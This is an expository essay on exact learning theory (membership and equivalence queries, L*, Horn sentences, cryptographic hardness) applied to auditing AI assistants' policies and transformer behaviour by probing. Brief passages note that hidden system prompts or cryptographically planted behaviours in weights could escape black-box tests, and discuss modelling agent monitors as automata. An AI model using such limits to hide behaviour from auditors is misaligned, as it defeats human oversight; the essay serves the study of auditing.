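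There are 2^20 possible hidden reasons and each probe can rule out at most one, so a learner that is told only that its hypothesis is wrong, without a counterexample, may need 1,048,575 queries. Angluin's proof also allows the learner subset queries, and Raymond Board extended it to disjointness and exhaustiveness queries. With counterexamples, the learner needs at most 22 equivalence queries and 840 probes, because the rule has only 21 reasons, but someone still has to find the one request that reveals the hidden reason.

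A report gives the learner a starting point that it might never have reached by probing, and the learner then probes to find out which parts of the report matter.

### Facts that count in both directions

The algorithm needs each fact to count in a known direction, which the developer can sometimes arrange by rewording the facts. A receipt counts in favour of a refund, so the rule uses "no receipt". An exception such as "unless a manager has approved" can be handled the same way, by making "no manager has approved" one of the facts.

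The difficulty arises when the same fact counts against one refund and in favour of another. Suppose the shop exempts new accounts from the receipt requirement. It now forbids a high amount without a receipt only on old accounts, and still forbids refunds to new accounts with changed addresses. A red team reports 1101, which has an old account. Removing the changed address leaves the request forbidden, so the learner ends with the reason ab, and the assistant begins refusing 1110, which the shop permits. The learner never tested whether the account had to be old, because its probes only removed facts.

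*On Exact Learning of d-Monotone Functions* extends learning with both kinds of query to rules built from d monotone parts in any combination. The refund rule with the exemption needs at most three such parts, which are "high amount without a receipt", "new account" and "new account with a changed address". If the parts have s minimal reasons in total, the running time for n yes/no facts grows as n(n + 1)/2 times (s/d + 1)^d. For thirty facts, two parts and twenty reasons, this is about 56,000. Because d is in the exponent, a policy with a few interacting exemptions is manageable, but one with dozens may not be.

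### L* and rules about the order of events

Some rules depend on what happened earlier, so a list of facts about a single request doesn't describe them well. For example, suppose an office agent can read private data (r), get approval (a) and send a message (s). Its operator forbids any log in which the agent sends a message while an earlier read is still unapproved. Approval covers every earlier read but no later one, so ras is permitted and ars is forbidden. A log that contains a violation stays forbidden whatever follows.

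Logs can be any length, so there are infinitely many, but a finite automaton for this rule needs only three states: no unapproved read, an unapproved read, and a violation. The learner can ask only whether a whole log is forbidden. It doesn't know the states and cannot observe them.

Angluin's algorithm L* infers an automaton's states from the verdicts on logs after further actions are added to them. *Learning Algorithms*, by Björklund, Björklund and Martens, describes the algorithm using an observation table. Each row stands for a log and each column for a continuation, and each cell contains the verdict on the log followed by the continuation. The upper part of the table holds logs that may represent states of the automaton, and the lower part holds the same logs extended by one action. If two logs have different rows, they must lead to different states, because adding the same continuation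 to both gives different verdicts in at least one column.

Before submitting a hypothesis, the learner makes sure that the table has two properties:

- The table is closed if every row in the lower part also appears in the upper part. Otherwise some action leads to a state that the upper part doesn't contain, and the learner moves that log up.
- The table is consistent if any two upper logs with the same row still have the same row after each possible action. Otherwise the learner has merged two different states, and it adds a column that separates them.

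When both hold, the learner can construct an automaton from the table. Each distinct row in the upper part is a state, and the row for a log extended by one action shows which state that action leads to.

For the office agent, the learner starts with the empty log in the upper part of the table and the empty continuation as the only column. It uses four probes, on the empty log, r, a and s. All four logs are permitted, so all the rows are the same and the first hypothesis has a single state and forbids nothing. The oracle returns the counterexample rs.

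The learner adds rs and its beginning, r, to the upper part. Filling in the table takes six more probes: rs, rr, ra, rsr, rsa and rss. The table is closed, but it isn't consistent. The empty log and the log r are both permitted, so they have the same row, yet adding a send gives a permitted log in the first case and a forbidden one in the second. The learner therefore adds s as a column, which amounts to asking of every log what would happen if the agent sent a message next. Some of these verdicts are already known, and the other seven take new probes: as, ss, rrs, ras, rsrs, rsas and rsss. The completed table is as follows:

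| Log | Part of the table | As it stands | If a send follows | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | upper | permitted | permitted | no unapproved read |
| r | upper | permitted | forbidden | unapproved read |
| rs | upper | forbidden | forbidden | violation |
| a, s, ra | lower | permitted | permitted | no unapproved read |
| rr | lower | permitted | forbidden | unapproved read |
| rsr, rsa, rss | lower | forbidden | forbidden | violation |

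The table is now closed and consistent, and it gives the correct three-state automaton, which the oracle accepts on the second equivalence query. The total is 4 + 6 + 7 = 17 distinct membership queries.

A learner with a little background knowledge needs fewer verdicts from a judge. The counterexample already showed that rs is forbidden. If the learner also knows that violations are permanent, it can infer that the six longer logs beginning with rs are forbidden too. That leaves ten logs for a judge to assess.

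### Why L* finishes

The proof relies on the Myhill–Nerode theorem. Two logs are equivalent if every continuation gets the same verdict after either of them. By the theorem, the smallest automaton for a rule has exactly one state for each group of equivalent logs. Logs with different rows are never equivalent, so the table cannot have more distinct rows than this automaton has states.

Every wrong hypothesis also forces the next one to be larger. Angluin proved that the automaton read from a closed and consistent table agrees with every cell, and that any automaton that agrees with the cells but behaves differently must have more states. After a counterexample, the learner's next hypothesis still agrees with all the old cells but classifies the counterexample correctly, so it behaves differently from the previous hypothesis and must have at least one more state. If the smallest correct automaton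 has m states, the learner can be wrong at most m − 1 times and needs at most m equivalence queries.

The number of probes is polynomial in the number of states, the number of possible actions and the length of the longest counterexample. Long counterexamples can require many probes in the original version, because the learner adds every prefix of the counterexample to the table. A log of 1,000 actions can produce up to 1,000 new rows, not counting extensions.

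The lecture notes *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries* describe a refinement by Rivest and Schapire that uses binary search to find the important step in the counterexample. The learner splits the counterexample, replaces the part before the split with the short log that represents the state it reaches in the current hypothesis, and probes the result. If the verdict changes, the hypothesis has lost information that matters before the split; otherwise, it hasn't yet lost any. The verdict must change between the beginning and the end of the log, so the learner can halve the remaining range with each probe.

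Suppose the first counterexample is a log of 1,000 actions in which the agent reads private data only once, at step 212, never gets approval, and sends a message only once, at step 640. The first hypothesis has one state, represented by the empty log, so replacing the beginning of the log deletes it. The shop's judge would forbid the remaining actions if they include step 212 and permit them otherwise. A binary search can therefore identify the read at step 212 as the event missing from the hypothesis's state in about ten probes. A developer reading the log from the end might have looked only at the send.

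With m states, k possible actions and counterexamples of at most n actions, this version needs at most m equivalence queries and m²(1 + k) + m log2 n membership queries. For ten states, six actions and counterexamples of up to 1,000 actions, that is at most 10 equivalence queries and about 800 membership queries, even though there are more than 10^778 possible logs of 1,000 actions.

The saving affects patching because the next hypothesis can fail on the same counterexample again. The original version puts the whole counterexample in the table, so the next hypothesis always gets it right, but the refined version keeps only one piece of it. In an example from the lecture notes, the learner receives the string bbb as a counterexample twice in a row. The first repair makes progress by adding a state to the hypothesis, but a developer who tested only the reported failure would think it had achieved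 nothing. Because the input still fails, the developer can reuse the old report instead of waiting for another one.

Both versions rely on the counterexamples. As described earlier, Angluin also proved that equivalence queries alone are not enough to learn automata efficiently if the learner must submit automata of moderate size. Probes alone are not enough either, because of the single-trigger problem. An automaton with n + 2 states can accept a single string of n binary digits and reject every other string.

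### If-then rules and a trap in minimising failures

Many requirements have the form "if these facts are true, this one must be true too". Logicians call such a requirement a Horn clause, and they call a rule that imposes several at once a Horn sentence. Reducing a report one fact at a time can fail on Horn sentences, even though they look almost as simple as monotone rules.

*Learning Conjunctions of Horn Clauses* (Angluin, Frazier and Pitt, 1992) gives an example that fits a payments agent. Suppose every large payment needs an approver, and every large foreign payment needs a tax form. A red team reports a large foreign payment that has an approver but no tax form. The learner first removes the approver. The payment now breaks both rules and is still unacceptable, so the learner leaves the approver out. It then removes "large", which makes the payment acceptable, so it puts "large" back.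 Finally, it removes "foreign", and the payment remains unacceptable because it has no approver.

The learner is left with only a large payment, which breaks a real rule, but not the one the red team's report was about. If the same report arrives again, the learner will repeat the same steps and find the approver rule again, so it may never find the tax rule. A developer who shortens a failing prompt to its essential part seems to face the same risk, since the shortened prompt may fail for a different reason.

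Angluin, Frazier and Pitt avoid this by comparing failures with one another. Their learner keeps a list of unacceptable cases. When a new one arrives, the learner compares it with each stored case to find the facts they share. If the stored case also has other facts, the learner asks whether a case with only the shared facts would be unacceptable. It replaces the first stored case for which the answer is yes with the smaller case. If there is no such stored case, it adds the new case to the list.

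This works because two cases that break the same if-then rule still break it after the learner discards the facts they don't share. For example, two large foreign payments without tax forms may differ in other ways, but keeping only what they share leaves a large foreign payment without a tax form, which still breaks the rule. Each stored case represents a different rule, so the list is never longer than the number of rules. Each replacement also removes at least one fact from a stored case. For m rules and n facts, the improved version of the algorithm needs on the order of mn equivalence queries and m²n membership queries.

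The result isn't known to extend even to requirements with two alternative conclusions, such as "every large payment needs an approver or a deposit". Learning these with probes is as hard as learning unrestricted lists of checks, and nobody knows an efficient way to do that.

### Other classes that both queries can learn

A read-once formula mentions each fact at most once. The refund rule is read-once because a, b, c and d each appear in a single reason. *Learning Read-Once Formulas with Queries*, by Angluin, Hellerstein and Karpinski, proves that both types of query together are enough to learn these formulas efficiently and that neither type is enough alone. If no fact is negated, however, probes alone are enough. A developer who knew that the shop's policy was of this kind could learn it without a red team. This result doesn't cover the policy with twenty pairs, because its hidden reason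 reuses facts from the pairs.

A decision tree checks one fact at a time, and each answer determines which fact it checks next, until it reaches a verdict. Bshouty's *Exact Learning via the Monotone Theory* (1993) proved that a learner using both probes and failure reports can learn decision trees efficiently. Probes alone are not enough, because a small tree can check all n facts in turn and forbid a single combination, which can take about 2^n probes to find. *Tight Bounds on Proper Equivalence Query Learning of DNF* (Hellerstein, Kletenik and colleagues, 2011) describes slower methods that use only failure reports. They take about n^(log s) time for a tree with s leaves, which grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than 2^n when the tree is small.

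Learning is easier when only a few facts matter. Guijarro, Lavin and Raghavan (1999), in *Exact learning when irrelevant variables abound*, studied rules that depend on a number of facts proportional to log n, such as ten out of a thousand. A learner can learn these rules efficiently with probes alone, and can choose all the probes before receiving any answers. An auditor could therefore prepare one fixed set of tests without knowing which facts are relevant. Equivalence queries alone are not enough to learn the same rules efficiently if the hypotheses must be decision trees.

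The last class consists of DNF formulas with at most k reasons, where a reason may now require some facts to be false. Angluin showed that a learner using both kinds of query can learn these formulas in time polynomial in n^k.

| Class | Learned with both queries | Are failure reports alone enough? | Are probes alone enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horn sentences | Angluin, Frazier and Pitt | No | No |
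| Read-once formulas | Angluin, Hellerstein and Karpinski | No | Only if no fact is negated |
| Decision trees | *Exact Learning via the Monotone Theory* | Not with trees as hypotheses, according to Guijarro and colleagues | No, unless only about log n facts matter |
| DNF with at most k reasons | Angluin | Not with hypotheses of the same form, unless P = NP; yes with lists of checks on at most k facts | No |

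Several answers in the third column depend on the form of the hypotheses, so, like the theorem about automata, they leave open whether a developer who submits neural networks could manage without probes. Angluin and Kharitonov, in *When Won't Membership Queries Help?*, summarise evidence that the developer could not do so for some of these classes. Kearns and Valiant had shown that predicting the verdicts of an unknown automaton from random examples is as hard as breaking certain apparently secure cryptographic systems, whatever form the predictor takes. The same is true of read-once formulas.

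This argument also covers learning from failure reports. A learner that succeeds with equivalence queries can be turned into one that uses random examples, by testing each hypothesis on a sample and treating the first error as the counterexample. An efficient method that learned automata from failure reports alone would therefore break the cryptography, even if its hypotheses were neural networks. The argument rests on unproven assumptions, unlike Angluin's theorem about automata.

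### Learning a rule without being able to write it down simply

An auditor usually wants a description that people can read, which can be harder to produce than correct predictions. Koch, Strassle and Tan (2023), in *Properly learning decision trees with queries is NP-hard*, proved that finding a smallest decision tree for an unknown rule is NP-hard even when the learner can ask membership queries and the tree may be wrong on a small proportion of inputs. *Superconstant Inapproximability of Decision Tree Learning* (2024) proved that the problem remains NP-hard even if the tree only has to be within a constant factor of the smallest size, for any constant.

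These results don't contradict Bshouty's theorem, because his learner doesn't have to express its hypotheses as small trees. It can end with a formula that is exactly correct but much harder to read than the original tree. This hardly matters to a developer, who only needs the assistant to behave correctly, but it could matter a great deal to an auditor who must explain the model to a regulator.

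The hardness result also concerns the worst-case distribution of inputs. Koch and colleagues contrast their theorem with a 2022 algorithm by Blanc, Lange, Qiao and Tan that uses queries to find decision trees in almost polynomial time when all inputs are equally likely. Real requests are not equally likely, but an auditor can choose to measure errors as if they were.

### Where AI systems might fit

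All the efficient methods above depend on the target having few distinct parts, which are reasons in a monotone DNF formula, states in an automaton, and requirements in a Horn sentence. The learner must also be able to separate these parts with single probes. It can remove one fact to test whether a reason depends on it, or add one send to test whether two logs lead to different states. Each failure report then exposes a part the learner had missed, and the probes isolate that part without disturbing what the learner already knows.

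Access rules are a plausible fit. An organisation that lets an agent use its systems typically decides what the agent may do from a list of attributes, such as the user's role, the sensitivity of the data and whether the destination is external. People write these rules, so the number of reasons is likely to be modest, and most attributes probably count in one direction. A judge can also answer probes easily by checking a made-up combination of attributes against the policy. The methods could still be useful when a written policy exists, because the code that enforces it may contain mistakes and the auditor would be learning what the code actually does.

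Automata can plausibly model tool-call protocols. Requirements such as "authenticate before querying" and "get approval before sending" need only a few states, and a program that blocks forbidden calls has to track those states. L* also assumes that every probe starts from the same initial state. An auditor can usually restart a blocking program, but an agent with persistent memory might carry information from one probe to the next.

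Combining simple components can produce a complex system. Suppose ten monitors each have three states, and the system blocks a log if any of them rejects it. A single automaton for the whole system may need 3^10 = 59,049 states. With six possible actions, the bound on the number of probes for L* is then about 24 billion. If the auditor can probe each monitor separately, the bounds add up to fewer than a thousand probes, assuming logs of at most 1,000 actions. Access to the components can therefore matter more than the choice of algorithm. Angluin and Kharitonov showed that, under cryptographic assumptions, no efficient method, L* or otherwise, can predict arbitrary combinations of this kind from probes and random examples of the combined verdict.

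It is much less obvious that a language model's own responses to free text belong to one of these classes. The refund rule came with four facts that a tester could change independently, but a request for medical advice has no such list. Its tone, apparent purpose and level of detail might all affect the response, and rewriting the request to change one is likely to change the others. Even if a suitable list of facts existed, the theorems do not imply that training produces a network whose responses depend on only a few combinations of them.

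The difficulty can also arise for an agent that seems to follow a simple protocol. Suppose the model always asks for approval before sending private data, unless the data appears in a table. The symbols r, a and s don't record how the data appeared, so the same log sometimes leads to a message and sometimes doesn't, and no automaton over these three symbols can describe the model correctly. An auditor can check for this by running the same log with several wordings and formats. If the outcomes differ in a repeatable way, the description needs more symbols, such as separate ones for reading a table and reading a paragraph. If the outcomes agree, that is some evidence that the three symbols are enough, but another format could still produce a different result.

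## Proofs that some behaviours cannot be learned efficiently by probing

Adding symbols to a description helps an auditor only if probes can show which symbols matter and how they combine. For some classes of behaviour, no efficient method can work this out, however well the auditor chooses the probes. The proofs use cryptography, because a good cipher must stay unpredictable even to people who can test it as much as they like.

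### Decryption as the target

In public-key encryption, anyone can encrypt a message with a published key, but only the holder of a secret key can decrypt it. Suppose each message is a single bit, 0 or 1, and encryption is randomised, so each bit has many possible ciphertexts (encrypted forms).

In a chosen-ciphertext attack, the attacker submits ciphertexts of their choice and receives the decryptions. The attacker then gets a challenge, which is a new ciphertext encrypting a random bit, and must guess the bit without any more decryptions. A cipher withstands the attack if no efficient attacker can guess the bit with probability noticeably above one half.

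Angluin and Kharitonov treated the decryption function as the target, so c(x) is the bit that x decrypts to, and a request for a decryption is a membership query. They also gave the learner an easier goal than exact learning. It can ask membership queries and see random labelled examples, then must predict c(x) for one new random x with error probability at most 1/4. Any class that can be learned exactly and efficiently with membership and equivalence queries is also predictable in this sense. So if prediction is infeasible, exact learning is infeasible too, even with failure reports.

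The proof turns a successful learner into a codebreaker:

1. When the learner asks a membership query, the attacker requests that decryption and passes on the answer.
2. When the learner wants a random labelled example, the attacker flips a coin, encrypts the result with the published key, and hands over the ciphertext and the bit.
3. When the learner asks for the input it has to predict, the attacker passes on the challenge.
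4. The attacker gives the learner's prediction as their guess.

The guess is right at least three quarters of the time, which breaks the cipher. So if the cipher is secure against the attack, no efficient learner can predict its decryption function.

Angluin and Kharitonov obtained the same result for a learner that may keep probing after it sees the input whose output it has to predict, as long as it doesn't probe that exact input. If a model computed such a function, an auditor worried about one prompt would therefore gain nothing from running close variants of it.

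The theorem depends on unproven assumptions. Ciphers of the required kind exist if it is infeasible to factor certain large numbers, to invert the RSA cipher, or to recognise which numbers are remainders of squares. Proving that any of these tasks is infeasible would also show that P ≠ NP.

### Which classes can contain a cipher

The theorem applies to any class that can express decryption functions at a reasonable size. Angluin and Kharitonov showed that the following classes can:

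- Boolean formulas, which combine facts with "and", "or" and "not" in any way;
- constant-depth threshold circuits, which are networks of gates that each check whether enough of their inputs are true, with a number of layers that stays fixed as the input grows;
- unions and intersections of finite automata;
- automata that can move back and forth over their input, or that can have several possible next states;
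- context-free grammars.

Some of these classes are only slightly more complicated than classes that are easy to learn. A learner can use probes and failure reports to learn formulas that mention each fact once, but if a formula may mention each fact three times, the problem is as hard as learning Boolean formulas in general. If a formula mentions a fact six times, Angluin and Kharitonov replace the fact with six copies and mention each copy once. They then add a check that all six copies agree, which mentions each copy twice more. The new formula mentions each copy only three times, but it is as hard to predict as the original.

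The agreement check splits into two read-once formulas, so the whole rule can be an "and" of three read-once formulas, each easy to learn on its own. Angluin and Kharitonov left the case of two read-once formulas open, but either answer implies that, for some learnable class, the "and" of two rules is not learnable. If a company runs two filters in a row and shows the auditor only the final verdict, the combination could be infeasible to learn even though each filter is simple.

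Under the same assumptions, even automata become infeasible to learn if the learner may probe only some inputs. L* needs a verdict on every log it constructs, including logs that might never occur in practice.

### Why probes may not help with lists of reasons

Angluin and Kharitonov used digital signatures to prove a weaker result for unrestricted DNF formulas. A digital signature is a tag that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The proof is easiest to follow for lists of checks (CNF formulas), which are DNF formulas with AND and OR swapped.

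We can extend any list of checks so that each input also includes a signature and a written record of the steps for verifying it. The extended list rejects every input without a valid signature. The record keeps the list simple, because the added checks only have to confirm that each step follows from the one before.

The learner cannot forge signatures, so its only valid ones came with the random examples, whose answers it already knows. A probe on anything else returns "rejected". A method that learns the extended list with probes can therefore be converted into one that learns the original list without them. So if a learner cannot predict CNF and DNF formulas without probes, it cannot predict them with probes either. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible for even polynomial-size circuits to invert.

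Nobody knows which of the two possibilities is true. The argument also uses examples that the learner could not have produced, because they carry signatures. Angluin and Kharitonov left open whether probes help when the learner can generate typical inputs itself, as a developer often can.

### Hardness on ordinary inputs

Angluin and Kharitonov's decryption proof has a similar weakness, because it requires the learner to predict behaviour on encrypted bits, which no customer would type. This leaves open whether an auditor could predict a model's behaviour on ordinary requests. Kharitonov's *Cryptographic Hardness of Distribution-specific Learning* (1993) rules this out for Boolean formulas and constant-depth threshold circuits when all inputs are equally likely. If factoring is hard, no efficient learner with membership queries can do even slightly better than guessing for all targets in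 these classes.

The proof uses a method by Blum, Blum and Shub for generating bits that look random. The method starts with the product of two primes, such as 437 = 19 × 23. The first number here is 9, and each later number is the remainder when the square of the previous one is divided by 437. This gives 9, 81, 6, 36, 422, 225, 370, 119. Each odd number becomes a 1 and each even number a 0, which gives the bits 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1. If the primes are large enough, no efficient method can tell such bits from coin tosses unless it can also factor the product.

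In Kharitonov's hard rules, the last k facts of an input are read as a number, and the answer is the bit at that position in the sequence. With k = 3, eight probes reveal the whole rule. With k = 40, there are over a trillion positions, and a learner that makes a million probes sees only about one in a million of them. A random input almost certainly lands on a position the learner hasn't seen, and predicting that bit better than chance would require distinguishing the sequence from coin tosses. A learner given more time could probe every position for a given k, but a larger k would again create too many positions for it to probe.

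Kharitonov extended the result to every distribution except those in which inputs repeat so often that memorising answers helps. He also assumed that polynomial-size circuits cannot factor integers. The learner can't get its error rate noticeably below one half, so accepting a small error rate doesn't help here, although it made the single-trigger class easy to learn.

Constant-depth circuits without threshold gates are somewhat easier to learn. Kharitonov needed a stronger assumption about factoring for these, and the time he proved necessary grows as n raised to a power of log n. This is slower than 2^n, but even n^(log n) is about 10^30 for a thousand facts. Mansour had found an algorithm that learns DNF formulas from probes in time on the order of n^(log log n) when all inputs are equally likely, which is about ten billion for a thousand facts, ignoring constants.

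### Enough information but too much computation

In these classes, a learner can have enough information to identify the rule but be unable to do the computation. If a 256-bit secret key determines the rule, there are at most 2^256 possible rules, so a learner could identify the right one after at most 256 failure reports by guessing the majority vote of the rules consistent with the reports so far. But it cannot practically compute a vote among 2^256 rules.

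Bshouty, Cleve, Gavaldà, Kannan and Tamon showed in 1996 that a learner given the additional computing power of an NP oracle can exactly learn any Boolean circuit of polynomial size from a polynomial number of equivalence queries. An NP oracle is an imaginary device that immediately solves any problem whose solutions are easy to check. *Learning with the Aid of an Oracle* (Tamon, 2014) summarises their results.

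The learner uses the NP oracle to draw a random sample of the rules consistent with the counterexamples so far, and takes a majority vote over the sample instead of over all of those rules. A polynomial number of rules is enough to approximate the full vote. If the target circuit has size s and n inputs, the hypotheses have size on the order of sn + n log n, which is not much larger than the target.

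Similarly, if a learner with unlimited computing power can identify every rule in a class with polynomially many probes (membership queries), then an efficient learner with an NP oracle can too. This result doesn't help with the single-trigger class, where a learner may need 2^n − 1 probes no matter how much it can compute.

The same work also shows how much the theory requires of a red team, because subset and superset queries together can replace the NP oracle. Suppose a learner wants to know whether any request satisfies a complicated formula g. It asks whether the shop forbids every request that satisfies g, and whether the shop permits every such request. If both answers are "yes", no request satisfies g, because the shop would have to both forbid and permit any that did. If either answer is "no", the counterexample is a request that satisfies g.

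Finding an input that satisfies a formula is a standard example of a hard NP problem. A red team that could find a harmful payout or a needless refusal whenever one existed would be solving such problems, and no real team can do this for every possible assistant.

Without an NP oracle, nobody knows an efficient way to learn even DNF formulas from failure reports. According to Tamon, the best known method takes roughly 2^(n^(1/3)) time, ignoring logarithmic factors in the exponent.

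### Tests sent in batches

Efficient learning can also require many rounds of queries. In each round, the learner sends a batch of queries and waits for all the answers before choosing the next batch. A test suite that an auditor writes in advance has only one round.

*Cryptographic Limitations on Parallelizing Membership and Equivalence Queries with Applications to Random-Self-Reductions* (Fischlin, 2001) proves that having one fewer round of parallel probes can make learning infeasible, assuming one-way functions exist. For any fixed polynomial d(n), there is a class that a learner can learn exactly with d(n) + 1 rounds of probes. With only d(n) rounds, no efficient learner can predict it even slightly better than by guessing, even with equivalence queries. The learner finds a secret key by following a particular sequence of queries, and if it stops one round early, it has no useful part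 of the key.

Fischlin calls this class "somewhat artificial", but he also reports limits for natural classes. Bshouty and Cleve proved that exact learning of monotone DNF formulas or read-once formulas with polynomially many queries takes on the order of n/log n rounds, even with unlimited computing power. For a thousand facts, that is about 100 rounds, ignoring constants. Balcázar and colleagues proved that efficient learners also need on the order of n/log n rounds for automata with n states, and that this many is enough.

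An organisation that tests each model with one fixed suite therefore cannot always make up for the lack of follow-up tests by enlarging the suite. A fixed suite is enough for some rules, such as those that depend on only about log n facts.

### From threshold circuits to language models

Most language models are transformers, neural networks that process a sequence of tokens through a fixed number of layers. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) proved that constant-depth threshold circuits can simulate any transformer whose numerical precision, in bits, grows logarithmically with input length. The problems that such circuits can solve form the complexity class TC0. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), an overview, reports that essentially all known results place transformers inside TC0 when they answer without writing intermediate steps.

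To show that transformers are infeasible to learn, someone has to prove that they can compute the threshold-circuit functions that are hard to learn. An upper bound showing that constant-depth threshold circuits can compute everything transformers can is not enough, because these circuits can also compute functions that are easy to learn, such as the refund rule.

Such proofs exist for padded transformers, which have blank tokens added to their input. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, proved that an idealised transformer with polynomially many blank tokens can solve exactly the problems in TC0. They start with a logical formula that can refer to positions in the input and take majority votes over them. If the formula has k variables and the input has length n, n^k blank tokens give each combination of positions its own token. Each layer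 then evaluates one more level of the formula for all combinations at once. *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025) also proves that padding is enough to compute everything in TC0.

Merrill and Sabharwal simplify by assuming that each attention head (the part of a transformer that looks up information at other positions) uses only the positions with the highest score. Svete, Merrill and colleagues showed in *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) that the equivalence also holds for the softer attention that real models use, and for different network widths. Precision matters more, because if the number of bits stays fixed as the input grows, padded transformers can solve only the problems in AC0, the class for constant-depth circuits without threshold gates.

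Evaluating a constant-depth threshold circuit from a written description is a TC0 problem, so one padded transformer can read the description and an input and compute the circuit's output. If an operator puts the description in a hidden system prompt, the instructions that come before a user's message, an auditor who can choose messages but cannot see the system prompt has to learn an unknown threshold circuit. By Kharitonov's theorem, no efficient auditor can do this for every system prompt, even though the model's weights contain no secret.

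A chain of thought, in which the model writes intermediate tokens before its answer, makes padding unnecessary. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) proved that with a logarithmic number of steps, transformers can still solve only problems that need very little memory. With polynomially many, they solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (2026) cites a more precise result, that a chain on the order of r tokens is enough to solve any yes/no problem that a Turing machine (a standard model of a computer) can solve in r steps. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) showed that if each input length can have its own transformer, transformers with chain of thought can simulate every circuit of polynomial size. The secret can then be part of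 the network itself.

With a long chain of thought, the hardness result also needs a weaker assumption. Valiant had observed that general Boolean circuits are unpredictable with membership queries if one-way functions exist, so the proof no longer depends on factoring being hard.

| Transformer | What it can compute | Assumption under which some behaviours are infeasible to learn by probing |
|---|---|---|
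| No padding or chain of thought, logarithmic precision | At most TC0 | The upper bound doesn't settle this |
| Padded, logarithmic precision | Exactly TC0 | Factoring is hard |
| Padded, fixed precision | Exactly AC0 | Factoring is hard in a stronger sense |
| Chain of thought with polynomially many steps | Everything computable in polynomial time | One-way functions exist |

The first row is unresolved partly because attention compares pairs of positions. Svete and colleagues explain that this limits the parallel work a transformer can do without padding to at most quadratic in the input length, and that it is unclear how a transformer could carry out computations that need more.

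These results apply to an auditor who sees only final answers. A visible chain of thought can reveal much more. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026) studies simple models in which each new token depends on a weighted sum of earlier ones. Learning them from inputs and final answers alone is infeasible under cryptographic assumptions. Examples that include the intermediate steps can make the task easy if all the chains come from the same process, but this is less clear if they come from several. An auditor could benefit similarly only if the visible chain is the computation that produced the answer.

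### Neural networks with numerical inputs

Simpler networks can also be hard to learn by probing. In a ReLU network, each unit outputs a weighted sum of its inputs, or zero if that sum is negative. *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks* (Chen, Gollakota and colleagues, 2022) proves that no efficient learner can learn all ReLU networks of a certain constant depth, assuming either of two standard cryptographic conjectures. This holds even if the learner can see the network's exact output on any input it chooses and only has to achieve a small average error on inputs drawn from a normal distribution.

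The proof starts with a rule on yes/no facts that is hard to learn, and builds a ReLU network that rounds each numerical input to "yes" or "no" and then applies the rule. A ReLU network cannot jump between values, so its rounding is unreliable near the boundary, and the network is built to output zero there. The network's output at any point can be worked out from the original rule's value on the rounded inputs. Probing the network with finely adjusted numbers therefore gives a learner no more information than membership queries on the original rule would.

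How hard a network is to learn from queries depends on its depth. Chen and colleagues cite an earlier algorithm that efficiently learns any ReLU network with one hidden layer from queries. Nobody knows exactly how many layers make learning from queries infeasible. Chen and colleagues connect this to an old open question about how shallow a circuit can be and still compute a function that looks random. Under a related assumption, two hidden layers are enough to make learning infeasible when the learner has only random examples.

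Another cited algorithm learns networks of any depth from random examples, provided the units have no constant terms. Its running time is polynomial in the number of inputs but may grow very quickly with network size, so it is practical only for very small networks.

### What this means for trained models

All these theorems are about the worst case in a class. They show that some network weights or hidden prompts produce behaviour that no efficient prober can predict, but not that training ever produces such weights.

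There is some reason to think ordinary training rarely produces behaviours that cannot be learned efficiently by probing. If gradient descent could learn an arbitrary decryption function from inputs and answers alone, it would be the efficient learner that the theorems rule out. A model could still compute such a function if someone supplied the key in a prompt, or if the training examples included the intermediate steps. Someone who controls a model's weights can also use cryptography to plant behaviours that black-box tests cannot find.

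None of this makes a trained network easy to audit. Training mainly shapes a model's behaviour on inputs like those in the training data. Its behaviour on other inputs is a by-product, and the theorems don't establish how complicated that behaviour is. Trained language models may have helpful structure, such as a low logit rank (a regularity in the scores they give to possible continuations). However, *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (2025) includes a simple class of models that is still hard to learn from samples alone.

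Ciphers are probably a minor concern for a developer learning the specification, since people's idea of acceptable behaviour is unlikely to depend on a secret key. The doubts about DNF formulas are more relevant, because a real policy may well be a long list of reasons in which the same fact counts for a refund in one case and against it in another. Nobody knows an efficient way to learn every policy of that kind.

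### Giving the auditor access to the inside

An auditor with a copy of a model's weights doesn't have to treat the model as a black box, but still needs a useful description of what it does, or a way to find the inputs on which it fails. In a formal sense, the auditor has already learned the model exactly, because the copy gives the same output as the model on every input. Finding the failures can still be hard, just as it can be hard to find an input that satisfies a formula even when the formula is written out in full.

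*Restriction Access* (Dvir, Rao and colleagues, 2011) studied a middle ground between seeing only a device's answers and seeing the whole device. The learner fixes some inputs and receives a simplified copy of the device for the inputs that remain open. Suppose the device contains the refund rule. If the learner fixes a high amount and an old account, the simplified copy is "forbid if there is no receipt". Fixing all four facts gives a single verdict, as with a membership query, and fixing none gives the whole rule.

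This makes decision trees easy to reconstruct, even if the learner leaves only two facts open at a time. The fact at the top of the full tree is also at the top of every simplified tree in which it is open, and no other fact is. The learner can therefore find the top fact by trying every pair. It then fixes that fact to "yes" and to "no" in turn, and repeats the process in each branch.

Dvir and colleagues also considered a learner that cannot choose which facts to fix. It receives copies based on random inputs, and each fact stays open with probability μ. As in PAC learning, the learner only has to reach a small error rate. In this model, decision trees are efficiently learnable for every μ above zero, and DNF formulas are efficiently learnable when μ is at least 0.365. Researchers don't know of an efficient PAC learner for either class that sees only inputs and answers.

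For DNF formulas, the method treats short and long reasons differently. A short reason has a fair chance of appearing with all its facts open, so the learner can collect these and discard those that contradict the verdicts it sees. A long reason usually appears with some facts missing. The learner reconstructs the full reasons by combining many incomplete copies, much like rebuilding a set of records from copies with random entries erased.

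Simplified copies do not make every class learnable. Dvir and colleagues give the example of identity-based encryption, in which each user holds the part of the decryption function that works on messages addressed to them. Some of these systems are designed to stay secure even if several users pool their parts, so many simplified copies together do not reveal the whole function.

In an earlier model, the learner sets wires inside a circuit to chosen values but sees only the final output. This resembles activation patching, in which researchers overwrite values inside a neural network and observe how its output changes.

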